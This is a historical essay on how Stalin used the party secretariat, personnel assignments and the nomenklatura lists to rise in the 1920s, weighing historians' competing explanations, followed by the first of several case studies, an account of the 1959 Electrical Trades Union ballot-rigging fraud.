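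On April 3, 1922, the new Central Committee elected Stalin general secretary, with Vyacheslav Molotov and Valerian Kuibyshev as the other two secretaries. Pravda's *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary* (1922), a notice of a few lines, gave their names, office address and the hours when each would receive visitors. According to a modern introduction to the notice, the party created the post to make administration more rational, supervise personnel work and enforce decisions through a growing network of secretaries. Stalin, who had a reputation as a tough and efficient organizer, seemed a natural choice.

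When Stalin became general secretary, he already sat on the Politburo and the Orgburo and headed the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection, a government department that checked on the rest of the administration. The meeting that appointed him also adopted a draft by Lenin asking for new candidates to run the Inspection, with the stated purpose of releasing Stalin from it completely. He left it on April 25.

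Until 1922, the party changed its secretaries often. Archontology's *USSR* shows that none of the three secretaries whom the Central Committee elected in April 1920 was still in office after March 1921. Stalin stayed after 1922, but his fellow secretaries kept changing. Jan Rudzutak, for example, replaced Kuibyshev in 1923 and left early the next year.

Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that 99 percent of those present had known very little about Stalin before 1924, in a passage quoted in *Revolution and Politics in Russia*. But according to Rees in *Leaders and Their Institutions*, a survey of what the archives added to earlier knowledge, insiders saw Stalin as the favorite to succeed Lenin, and he had a reputation for hard administrative work and political skill.

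### From a vacancy to an "election"

The party was sending officials out from Moscow before Stalin's appointment. Lewin (2003), in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*, traces the practice to the civil war after the revolution, when the party had too few capable people to run the places it held. If a town badly needed a party secretary, the center sent one. The party's rules required an election, so the local members elected the person who had just arrived. The shortage was real, and at first nobody seems to have intended to abolish local elections, but the practice continued after the war.

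By the mid-1920s, the procedure had become more regular. When a province needed a new secretary, the request went to Uchraspred, the Central Committee department that registered party officials and assigned them to posts. Its staff searched their records and recommended a candidate. Under Politburo decisions of March 1926, nominations for posts on the central lists could pass from the Secretariat through the Orgburo to the Politburo, and the rank of the post determined which body made the final decision. The approved candidate collected a travel pass and instructions, went to the province, and stood for election there.

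If a local organization objected to a nomination, a Central Committee secretary or the head of Uchraspred arbitrated. Its members could therefore protest only to the people who had proposed the candidate or to those people's superiors.

At the party's congress in April 1923, Stalin argued that a correct policy was only half the matter (Stalin 1923, *The Twelfth Congress of the R.C.P. (B.)*). He said the party also had to fill posts with people who understood its directives, accepted them as their own and could carry them out. Lewin points out that this left officials no part in choosing the policy and made failure the fault of whoever had carried it out.

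Stalin also had a practical argument for choosing people one at a time. The previous congress had ordered the Central Committee to mobilize at least a thousand party workers from Moscow for service elsewhere. The committee registered about 1,500 people and mobilized 700, of whom the receiving districts judged some 300 more or less suitable. Such mass drafts had worked in wartime, but Stalin thought the party now needed specialists and could find them only by examining individual qualifications.

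Stalin wanted Uchraspred to cover the whole administration and industry as well as the party's own committees. Its staff had just registered about 1,300 factory managers. The register showed that party members, though only 29 percent of the managers, ran the largest plants, with over 300,000 workers between them, while the other managers had no more than 250,000. Stalin also proposed a school to train 200 to 300 district secretaries within a year, since he considered the districts the weakest part of the party's organization. A year later, in the *Organisational Report of the Central Committee* (1924), he listed the registration, allocation and promotion of officials among the tasks by which to judge the party's progress.

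The volume of assignments grew quickly. Lewin, who draws on an article by two Russian authors, gives these totals, to which the last column adds a monthly average:

| Period | Officials assigned | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 10,351 | 863 |
| January to March 1923 | 6,088 | 2,029 |
| May to December 1923 | 12,227 | 1,528 |

These figures show that a central department was moving officials on a very large scale within a year of Stalin's appointment. They don't show how many of those officials were loyal to him. An official who moved twice may be counted twice, and many of the posts probably gave their holders no say in who went to a congress. Stalin told the 1923 congress that each nominee needed detailed study, but at 2,000 assignments a month, or nearly 70 a day, that can't have happened in most cases. Party members joked that the department's offices resembled a labor exchange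 or a transit depot, with people crowding the corridors to wait for their papers. At a meeting in December 1926, one speaker complained that almost all the party's activists had been shuffled from place to place in just two years.

Historians still disagree about what appointees felt they owed Stalin. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, calls the sources of Stalin's power "much described and little studied".

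### The nomenklatura lists

Uchraspred needed a way to tell which of these thousands of appointments mattered most. In mid-1923, a commission under Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich drafted a resolution on appointments, which the Central Committee and then the 1924 congress approved. The result was the nomenklatura, lists of posts that nobody could fill without the approval of a named party body.

The Central Committee revised its lists of posts in November 1925 and never published them. Appointments to posts on the first list needed the Central Committee's approval, while those on the second needed clearance from its personnel department, by then called Orgraspred. Further lists covered posts that other bodies were supposed to fill by election. A special commission approved the candidates for these posts before the vote, so even a government council that formally elected its own leaders would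 choose among people the party had already accepted.

According to Lewin, by mid-1926 the first list contained 641 top party and state posts, and a list of elective offices added 894, for a total of 1,535. The posts under central supervision included people's commissars, bank directors, military commanders, newspaper editors and the party secretaries of Moscow and Leningrad. Regional committees had orders to draw up their own lists for lesser posts.

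The 1,535 posts on the central lists were few compared with the thousands of assignments made each year, but they give a better idea of where the center concentrated its attention. By 1946, the Central Committee's lists had grown to more than 41,000 posts. The system met some open resistance in the 1920s. Two senior economic administrators, Bogdanov and Pyatakov, accepted that there should be central lists but objected to the number of posts on them and asked the center to consult the heads of the agencies concerned.

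Removing people could be more contentious than appointing them. In 1922 and 1923, the party's leaders in Moscow clashed with a group of Georgian Communists around Budu Mdivani, who opposed merging Georgia into a federation with its neighbors. In Gregor's account, the Georgian central committee was not compliant enough for Stalin, and so was replaced by a newly appointed one. But Stalin told the congress that Moscow had recalled the members of Mdivani's group because Mdivani had won only about 18 of 122 votes at one Georgian party congress and about 20 of 144 at the next, and because the group had repeatedly disobeyed decisions.

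Both accounts could be partly true. Even if Stalin's figures are right, they show only that most delegates opposed Mdivani. A vote among delegates is poor evidence of members' opinions if the center helped choose the local party's leaders. At the same congress, the Georgian delegate Filipp Makharadze called the episode a rare event in the party's life, though Gregor notes that the center had intervened in similar ways before.

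### Minutes, meetings and Lenin's notes

The documents show less clearly how far Stalin controlled what the Politburo read and discussed. It met weekly until September 1929, and its protocols, which Stalin signed, list the people present, the agenda and the decisions. They don't record votes, because members preferred to reach a consensus, and there seem to be no verbatim transcripts. Rees finds that the protocols contain little about how members conducted business. They therefore can't establish who prepared the papers for a meeting or kept an item off the agenda. Before the archives opened, the historian Niels Erik Rosenfeldt argued that policy was shaped mainly in the Secretariat's subdepartments and Stalin's private office, but scholars then had to rely heavily on émigrés' accounts.

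The politicians who lost did leave complaints. Leon Trotsky, Stalin's best-known rival, protested repeatedly between 1923 and 1925 that Stalin and his allies settled the important decisions before the Politburo met. Trotsky was not a neutral witness, but Sergei Syrtsov, who had no part in his quarrel, made a similar complaint in 1930, protesting that some members were being left out of the Politburo's deliberations. Members of any committee may talk beforehand, but when a committee avoids formal votes, a small group that agrees its position in advance has a large advantage, because the other members face a consensus that already exists.

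The best-documented example of control over information concerns Lenin. He fell seriously ill in 1922, and between late December and early January he dictated a series of notes, apparently for the next congress. On December 24, Lenin (1922) wrote that Stalin had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and might not always use it with enough caution. He also criticized Trotsky, whom he called perhaps the most capable man on the Central Committee but too sure of himself and too absorbed in administration. On January 4 he added that Stalin was too rude to be general secretary. He asked his comrades to find a way to replace Stalin with someone more patient, loyal and polite, but didn't propose reducing the powers of the post.

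Gregor warns that the evidence on how the leaders handled the notes is not entirely clear. Only the notes on the treatment of non-Russian nationalities appear to have reached the Politburo before the congress of April 1923. Lenin was especially worried about Stalin's conduct in Georgia. At Stalin's insistence, the Politburo decided to keep these notes secret, but rumors about them spread.

The leaders then found a way to inform the delegates of the notes without allowing a debate. The day before the congress opened, they held a new kind of preparatory meeting, with one representative for every ten delegates. On April 18 the congress presidium, chaired by Lev Kamenev, decided to read the notes to this smaller group and then acquaint the delegations with them. Nobody was to raise them on the floor. When Mdivani tried to quote a letter in which Lenin supported the Georgians, he was ruled out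 of order.

Stalin didn't arrange this alone. Kamenev and Grigory Zinoviev were then his allies against Trotsky, and Gregor writes that both sides preferred to keep their differences out of public view. Trotsky declined to give the main political report, which had always been Lenin's task, and so did Stalin. The congress ended without considering Lenin's request to move Stalin, and on April 26 the new Central Committee elected him general secretary again.

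The delegates did hear other criticism of the leadership. Yuri Lutovinov complained that members could no longer discuss their differences normally, and that this was driving opposition groups underground. Stalin replied that a party with 400,000 members and 20,000 local units would turn into a debating society if it discussed every major question from the bottom up. He added that a public debate would expose the party's plans to its foreign enemies. Michels had made a similar argument about size, but he saw the result as a loss of democracy, while Stalin defended it as necessary for governing.

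### A larger Central Committee

In his notes, Lenin also proposed enlarging the Central Committee to between 50 and 100 members, partly to keep a quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky from splitting the party. The new members were to be mainly ordinary workers and peasants, preferably without long service in government offices. They would attend every Politburo meeting and read all the Central Committee's documents. The leaders would then have worked in front of people they hadn't chosen and couldn't easily keep information from.

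At the 1923 congress, Stalin asked for a smaller enlargement of the committee, from the 27 members elected in 1922 to at least 40. He also wanted to increase the number of candidate members, who could attend and speak but not vote, from five to at least 15. He argued that a core of 10 to 15 members had become very skilled at directing the party's work, but that they were wearing out and risked becoming something like high priests, cut off from the masses. They needed successors, he said, and the party could train them only by giving them real work. He wanted people who were independent of the old personal quarrels on the committee. Some of the committee's members thought it should shrink instead.

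For the new seats, Lenin preferred people without administrative careers, while Stalin spoke of people with practical experience in the districts. Stalin's candidates were more likely to be officials whose next post depended on the Secretariat. As calculated earlier, an increase from 27 to 40 seats could give a leader a majority, but that depended on how the new members voted. Gregor thinks the enlargement greatly helped Stalin fill the party's leading bodies with his supporters.

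Stalin's allies soon tried to limit his power. In the summer of 1923, Zinoviev secured seats on the Orgburo for himself, Trotsky, Kamenev and Korotkov. In Gregor's view this made no practical difference, because Stalin still controlled the Secretariat, which handled the daily work of appointments. But Stalin learned from it that he couldn't count on the Politburo, and he turned to larger bodies where he had more support.

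From then on, Stalin could choose which body decided a question. He used the Politburo or the Orgburo when he had a majority there, and otherwise took the question to a full meeting, or plenum, of the Central Committee, often held jointly with the Central Control Commission. From October 1923 he also invited supporters from other party organizations to these plenums, apparently to make the resolutions look widely supported. He told the 1924 congress that the center of decision-making had moved from the Politburo and Orgburo back to the Central Committee, which was formally a return to the rules.

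### Three contests

**The party debate of 1923–24.** In the autumn of 1923, Trotsky and other critics attacked the way the leaders ran the party. A joint plenum passed a resolution on the dispute in October, and the argument then spread to local meetings. On December 2 Stalin addressed party members in the Krasnaya Presnya district of Moscow. He opened the report, published as *The Party's Tasks* (1923), by saying that he was speaking for himself and not for the Central Committee.

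A party conference settled the dispute in January 1924 by condemning the opposition as a "petty bourgeois deviation". Under the 1922 rules, such a conference brought together representatives of provincial and regional committees and some other party bodies. This gave a large role to committees whose secretaries needed approval from above. The leaders relied mainly on procedure, by taking the dispute to this body, but earlier appointments had helped determine who the local officials were.

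Lenin died a few days after the conference. Stalin kept bringing supporters into the central offices and extending his control over provincial appointments, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lenin's Succession*. Trotsky lost one of his most powerful posts in January 1925 but kept his seat on the Politburo for nearly two more years.

**Leningrad, 1925–26.** Stalin's alliance with Zinoviev and Kamenev broke up after Trotsky was weakened. Zinoviev led the party organization in Leningrad, which gave him a base independent of the Secretariat. At the congress of December 1925, Kamenev denounced the general secretary's nearly dictatorial powers. The congress sided with Stalin and bypassed the Leningrad leaders by sending an appeal to all members of their organization.

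Control over appointments was decisive in Zinoviev's defeat in Leningrad. After the Fourteenth Party Congress in December 1925, the central party leadership replaced his supporters in the city's leadership, and Sergei Kirov, an ally of Stalin, took charge there. Zinoviev's local base could not protect him once party leaders in Moscow could choose who ran it.

The 1925 congress also changed the rules for disputes. Until then, any 40 delegates could present their own report alongside the official one, but Gregor records that this practice now ended. Members of the Central Control Commission gained full voting rights at joint meetings with the Central Committee. Zinoviev and Trotsky later joined forces, and in October 1927 a joint plenum expelled both from the Central Committee. Kamenev and five others attended the next congress that December with the Central Committee's permission, and could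 speak but not vote.

**Bukharin's group, 1928–29.** Nikolai Bukharin had supported Stalin against the earlier oppositions. They fell out in 1928, when Stalin moved toward collectivizing farming.

In 1928, according to Rees, Stalin used his position as general secretary to outmaneuver Bukharin and his allies in the Politburo by giving votes there to members of the Central Control Commission's presidium. Under the previous rules, a few of the commission's leaders could attend Politburo meetings and speak, but not vote. The attendance list for March 28, 1929, shows eight full members of the Politburo and seven members of the commission's presidium. If all seven could vote, they would have made up nearly half of those deciding.

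As in the earlier contests, Stalin also took the dispute to a larger body. In April 1929, a joint plenum of the Central Committee and the Central Control Commission condemned the "Bukharin faction". A party conference the same month ordered a purge of the membership, which Gregor says was partly aimed at suspected opposition sympathizers. The Control Commission had begun in 1920 as a concession to members who complained about abuses by party officials.

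## How much of Stalin's rise the secretariat explains

The usual explanation of Stalin's rise is the circular flow of power, a phrase associated with the American historian Robert V. Daniels. According to this account, Stalin, as general secretary, chose the party's provincial secretaries, who were loyal to him because they owed him their jobs. The secretaries controlled which delegates went to the party congresses, and the delegates kept Stalin in office and removed his rivals. In this simple form, the account needs all of these claims to be true, but since the archives opened, historians have found little to support the claim about loyalty.

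### The case for the office

Boris Souvarine, a French former Communist and early biographer of Stalin, gives an especially strong version of the account in *Stalin* (1978). He thought the secret of Stalin's power lay in Uchraspred, the department that assigned officials to posts. In his view, earlier secretaries had filed documents and sent out circulars without encroaching on the Central Committee, but Stalin and his assistants used transfers and promotions to neutralize able opponents and favor "docile mediocrities". They could then shape the regional committees, and through them the conferences and congresses that defeated Trotsky, Zinoviev and Bukharin in turn.

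Graeme Gill, an expert on the Stalinist political system, identified three sources of the general secretary's power (summarized in McDermott, *Stalin*, 2006). Stalin influenced the Politburo's agenda and the information it received. His private office worked closely with the Secretariat's Secret Department, which seems to have prepared most of the papers for the leading bodies. He was the only full member of the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, so he could follow an appointment through all three.

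Harris (2017) writes in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed* that the standard explanation still dominates, and cites Stephen Kotkin's biography *Stalin: Paradoxes of Power* (2014) as a recent example. Harris rejects this explanation, which he summarizes as the view that Stalin wanted total power and used the secretariat's control over appointments to build a personal following. Kotkin, unlike Souvarine, wrote long after the archives opened, so access to the files hasn't settled the argument.

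### Whether Stalin picked the secretaries

The Bolsheviks had about 20,000 members in February 1917 and more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s. The newer members had much less education on average, and the party needed them to staff a state. When Stalin took over the Secretariat, his main job was to set up basic personnel records and find people for a fast-growing network of regional organizations. Harris found that the Secretariat could barely cope, and he quotes its records on assigning officials "completely blindly". He found very little evidence that Stalin used the Secretariat to appoint people for their loyalty to him.

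In the late 1970s and the 1980s, before the archives opened, some scholars began to doubt that Stalin could be sure of party officials' personal loyalty. Harris writes in his earlier chapter on Stalin as general secretary that substantial new evidence from the archives has reinforced their views.

Historians also disagree about how many people the center assigned. Harris's chapter gives about 22,500 assignments between the congresses of March 1921 and spring 1922, and just over 6,000 between those of April 1923 and May 1924. Lewin gives more than 12,000 for the last eight months of 1923 alone, twice Harris's figure for a longer period that includes those months. One of them may be counting only the more senior posts. Or one may have attached a figure to the wrong months, since Lewin's total for January to March 1923 is also just over 6,000.

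Figures from the political scientist Merle Fainsod, quoted by Souvarine, don't resolve the conflict. Fainsod gives more than 10,000 assignments for the year before April 1923, close to Lewin's total for 1922. For the two years between the congresses of December 1925 and December 1927, he gives 8,761, or about 365 a month. The monthly rate had therefore fallen a long way by the later 1920s, but it isn't clear when, and the timing affects the argument about blind assignment. Careful selection would have been impossible for most posts at Lewin's rate of about 1,500 a month in late 1923, but easier at Harris's rate of about 460, which slightly weakens Harris's own case.

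Harris's case also depends partly on an absence of evidence. An official who chose a candidate because he would vote the right way had no need to record the reason. The department could also have assigned thousands of people blindly while Stalin chose a few dozen with care. He needed reliable people to run the big provinces much more than to run factories.

Some of the people Stalin could rely on were old acquaintances. McDermott describes a group of followers from the Caucasus, the civil war campaign at Tsaritsyn and the Ukrainian party, including Kirov, who later took over Leningrad. Stalin had begun to gather this group before he became general secretary, so although the Secretariat helped him find posts for such people, it hadn't made them loyal. McDermott also cites the political scientist T. H. Rigby, who thought patronage was already so common among provincial officials that Stalin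 could more easily use central appointments to build a national machine loyal to himself. If Rigby is right, an appointee might have regarded Stalin as his patron even if Stalin had never heard of him.

### Why the secretaries backed him

In December 1923, Trotsky demanded that party members elect all their committees and that the party's personnel departments lose the power to appoint local officials. These demands directly threatened provincial secretaries. Harris, who studied local party records from Vinnitsa in Ukraine and from the Urals, finds that provincial officials expected Trotsky's proposals to be disastrous. Feuds between party committees, government councils and district bosses were already paralyzing many organizations. Officials thought that elections by poorly educated members would make the feuds worse, just as the economy was beginning to recover. Stalin and his allies said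 they accepted elections in principle, but couldn't allow them in every committee every time.

In a passage McDermott quotes, Harris writes that the secretaries helped Stalin beat his rivals because they had "a common interest in it", not because they felt personally indebted to him. Stalin had won them over by attacking democracy within the party and strengthening their power in their own organizations. Davies and Harris add in *Joseph Stalin* that the Secretariat was invaluable to him as a source of information about what party officials wanted. He encouraged the officials' dislike of internal democracy and used it to harass his rivals and limit the spread of their ideas.

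Local minutes are better evidence of what officials said than of their motives. A secretary who feared losing an election would naturally talk about the harvest and the shortage of trained staff, and he may have been sincere about both. Either way, he had good reason to vote for Stalin, who opposed the elections.

In Harris's account, the secretaries and Stalin still kept each other in office, but out of common interest rather than personal loyalty. Secretaries who supported him out of interest would probably have left him if their interests changed, while personal followers might have stayed. If secretaries supported Stalin out of gratitude for their jobs, his appointees should have backed him more often than those in place before him, whereas if they all feared elections, both groups should have backed him about equally. A historian could test this by comparing the votes of congress delegates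 from provinces where Moscow had recently changed the secretary with those of delegates from provinces where it hadn't.

### From local secretaries to congress votes

Daniels also argued that membership of the Central Committee came with certain jobs. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, quotes Daniels's description of the committee as a stable set of "leading job slots", whose holders kept their elite status only as long as they kept their posts. If so, whoever made appointments to those jobs also chose much of the committee that elected the general secretary. Wheatcroft objects that formal rank didn't always mean taking part in decisions, because some members had only a ceremonial role. This objection matters less for the circular flow of power, since a ceremonial member could still vote.

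Trotsky's defeat in January 1924 is weak evidence that Stalin controlled delegates. Stalin had been general secretary for only 21 months. Zinoviev and Kamenev were also on his side, so officials loyal to any of the three would have voted against Trotsky.

The congress of December 1925 is a better test, because Zinoviev and Kamenev had turned against Stalin by then. The Leningrad delegates stood by Zinoviev, their local leader, while most of the others supported Stalin. This fits the claim that local leaders controlled delegates. Stalin's methods weren't unique to him, since Zinoviev had a similar political machine in Leningrad, but Zinoviev couldn't replace the secretaries of other provinces.

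Even so, the opposition might have lost a free vote. Merridale (1987), in *The Communist Party in Moscow 1925-1932*, finds that the Left and Right oppositions failed largely because they attracted little support in Moscow. People were generally reluctant to join a formal opposition, and most residents were apathetic or hostile toward the party as a whole. But Merridale also says that the Moscow party organization had less autonomy than other regional ones. And because the party could transfer or expel its critics, it is hard to tell lack of support from fear of showing it.

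### The secretaries before Stalin

The office alone probably does not explain Stalin's rise, because none of the secretaries who served between March 1919 and his appointment came to dominate the party. Elena Stasova was the first secretary under the new arrangements of March 1919. She had a seat on the Orgburo and a staff of five technical secretaries, according to Archontology. Nikolai Krestinsky joined her that November and stayed until March 1921, serving with two other colleagues from April 1920. Molotov was then one of three secretaries for a year before he became Stalin's deputy.

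These secretaries had more power than Souvarine suggests. The party created Uchraspred in 1920, when Krestinsky was a secretary. Souvarine himself records that at that year's congress one delegate complained that the leadership had sent people to Christiania (now Oslo), the Urals and Siberia, and another said that Ukraine had become a place of exile for unpopular comrades. In 1921, when Molotov was a secretary, the party sent Mikhail Tomsky to Turkestan after he helped the trade unions pass an unwelcome motion. On Harris's figures, the center assigned nearly four times as many people in Molotov's year as in 1923–24. So the party was already assigning officials in large numbers and transferring critics as punishment before Stalin became general secretary.

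Holding seats on several bodies can't fully explain Stalin's rise either. Krestinsky sat on the Politburo, the Orgburo and the Secretariat, the combination Gill thought so important for Stalin. But after he and his two fellow secretaries sided with Trotsky against Lenin in a dispute over the trade unions, Lenin's majority replaced all three in March 1921.

Stalin had less to fear from above. Lenin had his first stroke within two months of Stalin's appointment, as Seventeen Moments in Soviet History notes, and never fully returned to work. No other leader had enough authority to replace the general secretary without a coalition. Stalin also had more time in the post than his predecessors. By 1925, he had the nomenklatura lists, which identified the posts that mattered, and many local officials were afraid of elections.

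Stalin also came to the secretariat with more posts than Stasova or Molotov had. At the congress just before his appointment, Yevgeni Preobrazhensky asked how one man could run two government departments while sitting on the Politburo, the Orgburo and ten Central Committee commissions. Lenin replied that the party was short of people. According to Souvarine, Stalin also represented the Politburo on the governing board of the political police. Some of his power in 1922 therefore came from posts outside the secretariat, though he soon gave up one of the two departments.

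Too much changed between 1921 and 1923 for the comparison to show how much each change mattered, but it is evidence against any explanation that relies on the powers of the office alone.

### How closely Stalin ran the office

According to Rees, the archives suggest that historians may have exaggerated the role of the Secretariat and the Orgburo as Stalin's power base. Rees points out that Stalin never attended their formal meetings from 1929 onward, leaving them to Molotov and then to Kaganovich. But by then he had already beaten Trotsky and Zinoviev and was finishing off Bukharin, so his absence says little about how he won. Wheatcroft gives attendance figures for the earlier years, from which this table adds percentages:

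| Year | Secretariat and Orgburo meetings Stalin attended | Politburo meetings Stalin attended |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 94 of 122 (77%) | 79 of 80 (99%) |
| 1923 | 45 of 91 (49%) | 66 of 79 (84%) |
| 1924 | 32 of 87 (37%) | 59 of 76 (78%) |
| 1925 | 33 of 75 (44%) | 46 of 54 (85%) |
| 1926 | 10 of 81 (12%) | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| 1927 | 4 of 78 (5%) | 45 of 67 (67%) |
| 1928 | 13 of 87 (15%) | 51 of 53 (96%) |
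| 1929 | 1 of 85 (1%) | 49 of 51 (96%) |

By 1924, Stalin was missing more than half of the meetings on personnel and organization. In 1926 and 1927, while he was fighting both Trotsky and Zinoviev, he missed nearly all of them. This fits poorly with the popular picture of Stalin patiently choosing officials one by one. But appointments may still have mattered to him, since he could have given instructions outside the meetings to Molotov and Kaganovich, who were among his closest allies. Rees interprets Stalin's later absence as a sign of how much authority he already had.

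The Secretariat also had a procedural power largely unrelated to appointments. Wheatcroft explains that, by the late 1920s, anyone who brought a question to the Politburo had to supply a draft resolution. The Secretariat then decided whether to put the draft before a formal meeting or circulate it among the members for approval. A member who received a circulated draft could still object, but he had no meeting at which to persuade the others. The share of business the Politburo settled outside formal meetings rose from about 19 percent in 1922 to just over half by 1929. This growth supports Gill's point about the agenda, though much of it may reflect a heavier workload.

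### Explanations that depend less on the office

McDermott argues that Stalin was a skilled politician with persuasive policies as well as a manipulator of files. The best known of these policies was "socialism in one country", the idea that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions abroad. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History notes that it made Trotsky look as if he lacked faith in the country. In 1937 Stalin told close colleagues that he had won because ordinary party members supported him for his concrete achievements, though he had a motive to say so.

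Policy explains the earlier contests better than the last one, against Bukharin. Stalin defended the moderate economic policy of the mid-1920s alongside Bukharin, then abandoned it in 1928 and still beat him. If officials had supported Stalin mainly for that policy, many would probably have sided with Bukharin. But some may have welcomed the change. Merridale finds that a core of committed activists in Moscow supported the new course and even started parts of it.

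**Opponents' mistakes.** Trotsky was a late convert to Bolshevism who had often disagreed with Lenin, and he had helped weaken party democracy before he began to defend it. Harris adds that Trotsky was ill for much of 1923 and seldom came to the Politburo. His colleagues held meetings at his flat and thought they had reached an agreement with him in early December, but within days he began publishing articles that seemed to repudiate it.

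The leaders also had a chance to remove Stalin in 1924, when Lenin's request that the party find another general secretary reached delegates to that year's congress. According to McDermott, the leaders, including Trotsky, agreed to reveal Lenin's words only to a select gathering. Stalin offered to resign, but they refused. Zinoviev and Kamenev still wanted his help against Trotsky. As in Svolik's model of dictators and their allies, they could have acted while it was fairly safe, but they didn't yet see the danger clearly.

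In March 1921, on Lenin's initiative, the party banned factions, meaning groups of members with their own platforms. The party could then punish critics who worked together to win votes, while its leaders could organize their own supporters as the lawful majority. Stalin used the ban against each opposition in turn. It would have helped any leaders who held a majority, but as general secretary Stalin was especially well placed to use it, because his staff dealt with local organizations every day.

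### Protection and dismissal

The four claims look stronger if the one about loyalty is replaced with one about job security. A provincial secretary in the early 1920s often had enemies in his own town, and critics in Moscow wanted to make him face elections. When a feud paralyzed a local organization, the center preferred to transfer the people involved. A secretary in trouble therefore depended on Moscow whether or not it had appointed him. If he lost his post, officials there could find him a better one or a much worse one.

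Souvarine thought that fear of a worse post persuaded many middle-ranking officials more than any political argument did. A posting to a remote part of Siberia could ruin a man's health, and his family shared his fate. Souvarine was a bitter opponent writing half a century later, and he describes this fear without showing how many votes it changed. But his account fits with Harris's, because in both, officials had a reason to support Stalin even if he hadn't chosen them and didn't know who they were.

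This would explain how an overworked department that assigned people blindly could still be politically useful, and why secretaries who had owed nothing to Stalin might support him. Hand-picked allies still mattered in a few places, such as Leningrad after Zinoviev's defeat, but Stalin didn't need them in every province.

The arrangement suited local officials until the end of the decade, when Stalin began to impose impossible targets on them under the First Five-Year Plan. According to Davies and Harris, they then became less sure that he served their interests. But they could do little, because they had helped him destroy the party's internal democracy.

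## Case histories from unions, parties, a church and a state

Stalin's secretariat could fill thousands of posts. Insiders in most organizations have far fewer appointments to make, and some have relied on other means. Officials of a British union used their control of ballot papers, and an Australian party faction enrolled people who were members mainly in name. American Baptists used a chain of committees, and Czechoslovak Communists used their command of the police.

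### The Electrical Trades Union, 1959

The rules of Britain's Electrical Trades Union (ETU) gave its leaders little patronage. Its roughly 240,000 members elected the president, the general secretary and the other full-time officials every five years, and the Executive Council faced election every two years. In *Politics, industrial policy and democracy*, a history of the union after 1945, Smith (1988) cites the official history's claim that anyone who wanted office therefore had to please the members and not the leaders.

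Communists had nevertheless led the union since 1948. The Spectator's *Light and Liberty* reported that they made up about 1 percent of the membership but, with their sympathizers, held eight of the eleven council seats. Smith argues that they won these positions through genuine support, because many electricians liked their militancy over pay and cared less about their other politics.

By 1959 this support was weakening. Many Communists had left the party after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. In September 1959 Frank Foulkes, the union's popular president, beat an opponent little known outside Scotland by only 18,100 votes to 15,311. In December the general secretary, Frank Haxell, had to defend his post against John Byrne, an anti-Communist.

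The officials exerted control through the handling of the votes. A printer in Manchester sent ballot papers to the secretaries of about 700 branches, who posted them to the members entitled to vote. Members returned their papers to the branch, where two elected scrutineers counted them at a quarterly meeting. The result then had to reach head office by the first post on the fifth day after the meeting. Two national scrutineers could disqualify a late branch or excuse it, depending on whether it had broken the rules before, and head office kept the list of past offenders.

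This discretion had already proved useful in 1957, when Les Cannon, who had recently left the Communist Party, stood for the council against Jack Frazer, who was still a member. Head office disqualified eight branches and declared Frazer the winner by 2,023 votes to 1,451. Foulkes said on television that the missing votes would have made no difference, but Cannon would have won by 34 if head office had counted them. Smith finds that the disqualifications were within the rules, but the rules left room for favoritism. Head office disqualified one branch in Reading that had voted 50 to 12 for Cannon, but only mildly reprimanded another, which had voted 137 to 80 for Frazer, when its result arrived two days late.

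In the 1959 election, Haxell's side went beyond using the rules selectively. Mr Justice Winn, who heard *Byrne v Foulkes* in 1961, found fraud at several stages.

The rigging began when the union's office manager, James Humphrey, ordered 26,833 more ballot papers than the branches needed. The printer normally destroyed any surplus, but this time the union told him to send it to St Pancras station in London. Humphrey collected it and put it in a locked room at head office. The Spectator's *The Rigging* reported that only Humphrey had the key.

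Some of these papers were discovered because somebody posted them too early. The secretary of a Southampton branch sent out his members' ballot papers on a Saturday morning. There was no delivery on Sunday, so nobody could have received one before Monday. When he came home from work on Monday, he found four completed papers postmarked Sunday evening. The printer had produced 81 more papers for the branch than he had received.

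In Belfast, Communist candidates had never won more than 32 votes against Byrne, but Haxell now got 127. About 90 votes had come by post, and the secretary noticed that 48 of them had the same postmark. The judge found that Robert McLennan, the acting assistant general secretary, had carried fraudulent ballots to the city while visiting on union business. In Preston, the branch secretary changed Haxell's 101 votes to 191 by adding a tail to the zero.

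This wasn't enough, because on December 28 Byrne led by 978 votes among all the returns received by then. Somebody then made the returns from branches that had voted for Byrne appear late. Witnesses from 40 branches testified that they had posted their results in good time, but the union produced envelopes with late postmarks. When Cannon sorted the envelopes by place, he noticed that the postmarks followed a plausible route for a car journey. Those from Peterborough, Boston, Spilsby, Brigg and Doncaster were dated December 30, and those from Barnsley, Huddersfield, Whitby, Darlington and Bishop Auckland, farther along the route, were dated December 31. He concluded that somebody had driven around the country posting substitute envelopes.

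A private inquiry agent drove the routes and showed that they were possible. The union's lawyer objected that the journeys made little sense, because some stops gained Haxell fewer than 20 votes when a single larger branch on the same road could have gained him 150 or more. The judge was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that substitution had occurred in 27 of the 40 cases, and thought it probable in four others. In every case the branch had favored Byrne. The judge thought the scheme looked like the work of Haxell and Frazer, but he couldn't identify everyone who had posted the envelopes.

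Head office also decided which late results to accept. By Smith's account, it accepted them from 217 branches, of which 148 had broken the rules before. Counting those 148 gained Haxell a net 1,231 votes, more than the majority of 1,034 he was eventually credited with. It disqualified 109 branches, and 106 of them had voted for Byrne. The two national scrutineers had the formal authority to disqualify branches, but they made these decisions in about an hour and a half and relied on what officials told them about each branch's record, which gave those officials the real control. Byrne's side dropped any suspicion against the scrutineers early in the trial.

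In February 1960 the Executive Council accepted the result by eight votes to three. According to The Spectator's *To the Post*, Foulkes called the vote and recorded the result before Frank Chapple, a council member, could say that the council was entitled to a fuller report from the scrutineers. The judge concluded that Foulkes had called the vote early to prevent discussion of the disqualified branches.

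The fraud took about three months, from the ordering of the ballot papers to the council's vote. Byrne and Chapple needed another 17 months to overturn it. After a 38-day trial, the judge found that Haxell, Foulkes, McLennan, Frazer and Humphrey had conspired to keep Byrne out by "fraudulent and unlawful devices". He estimated that Byrne had won by at least 1,150 votes, and probably by about 1,500. On July 3, 1961, he declared Byrne general secretary.

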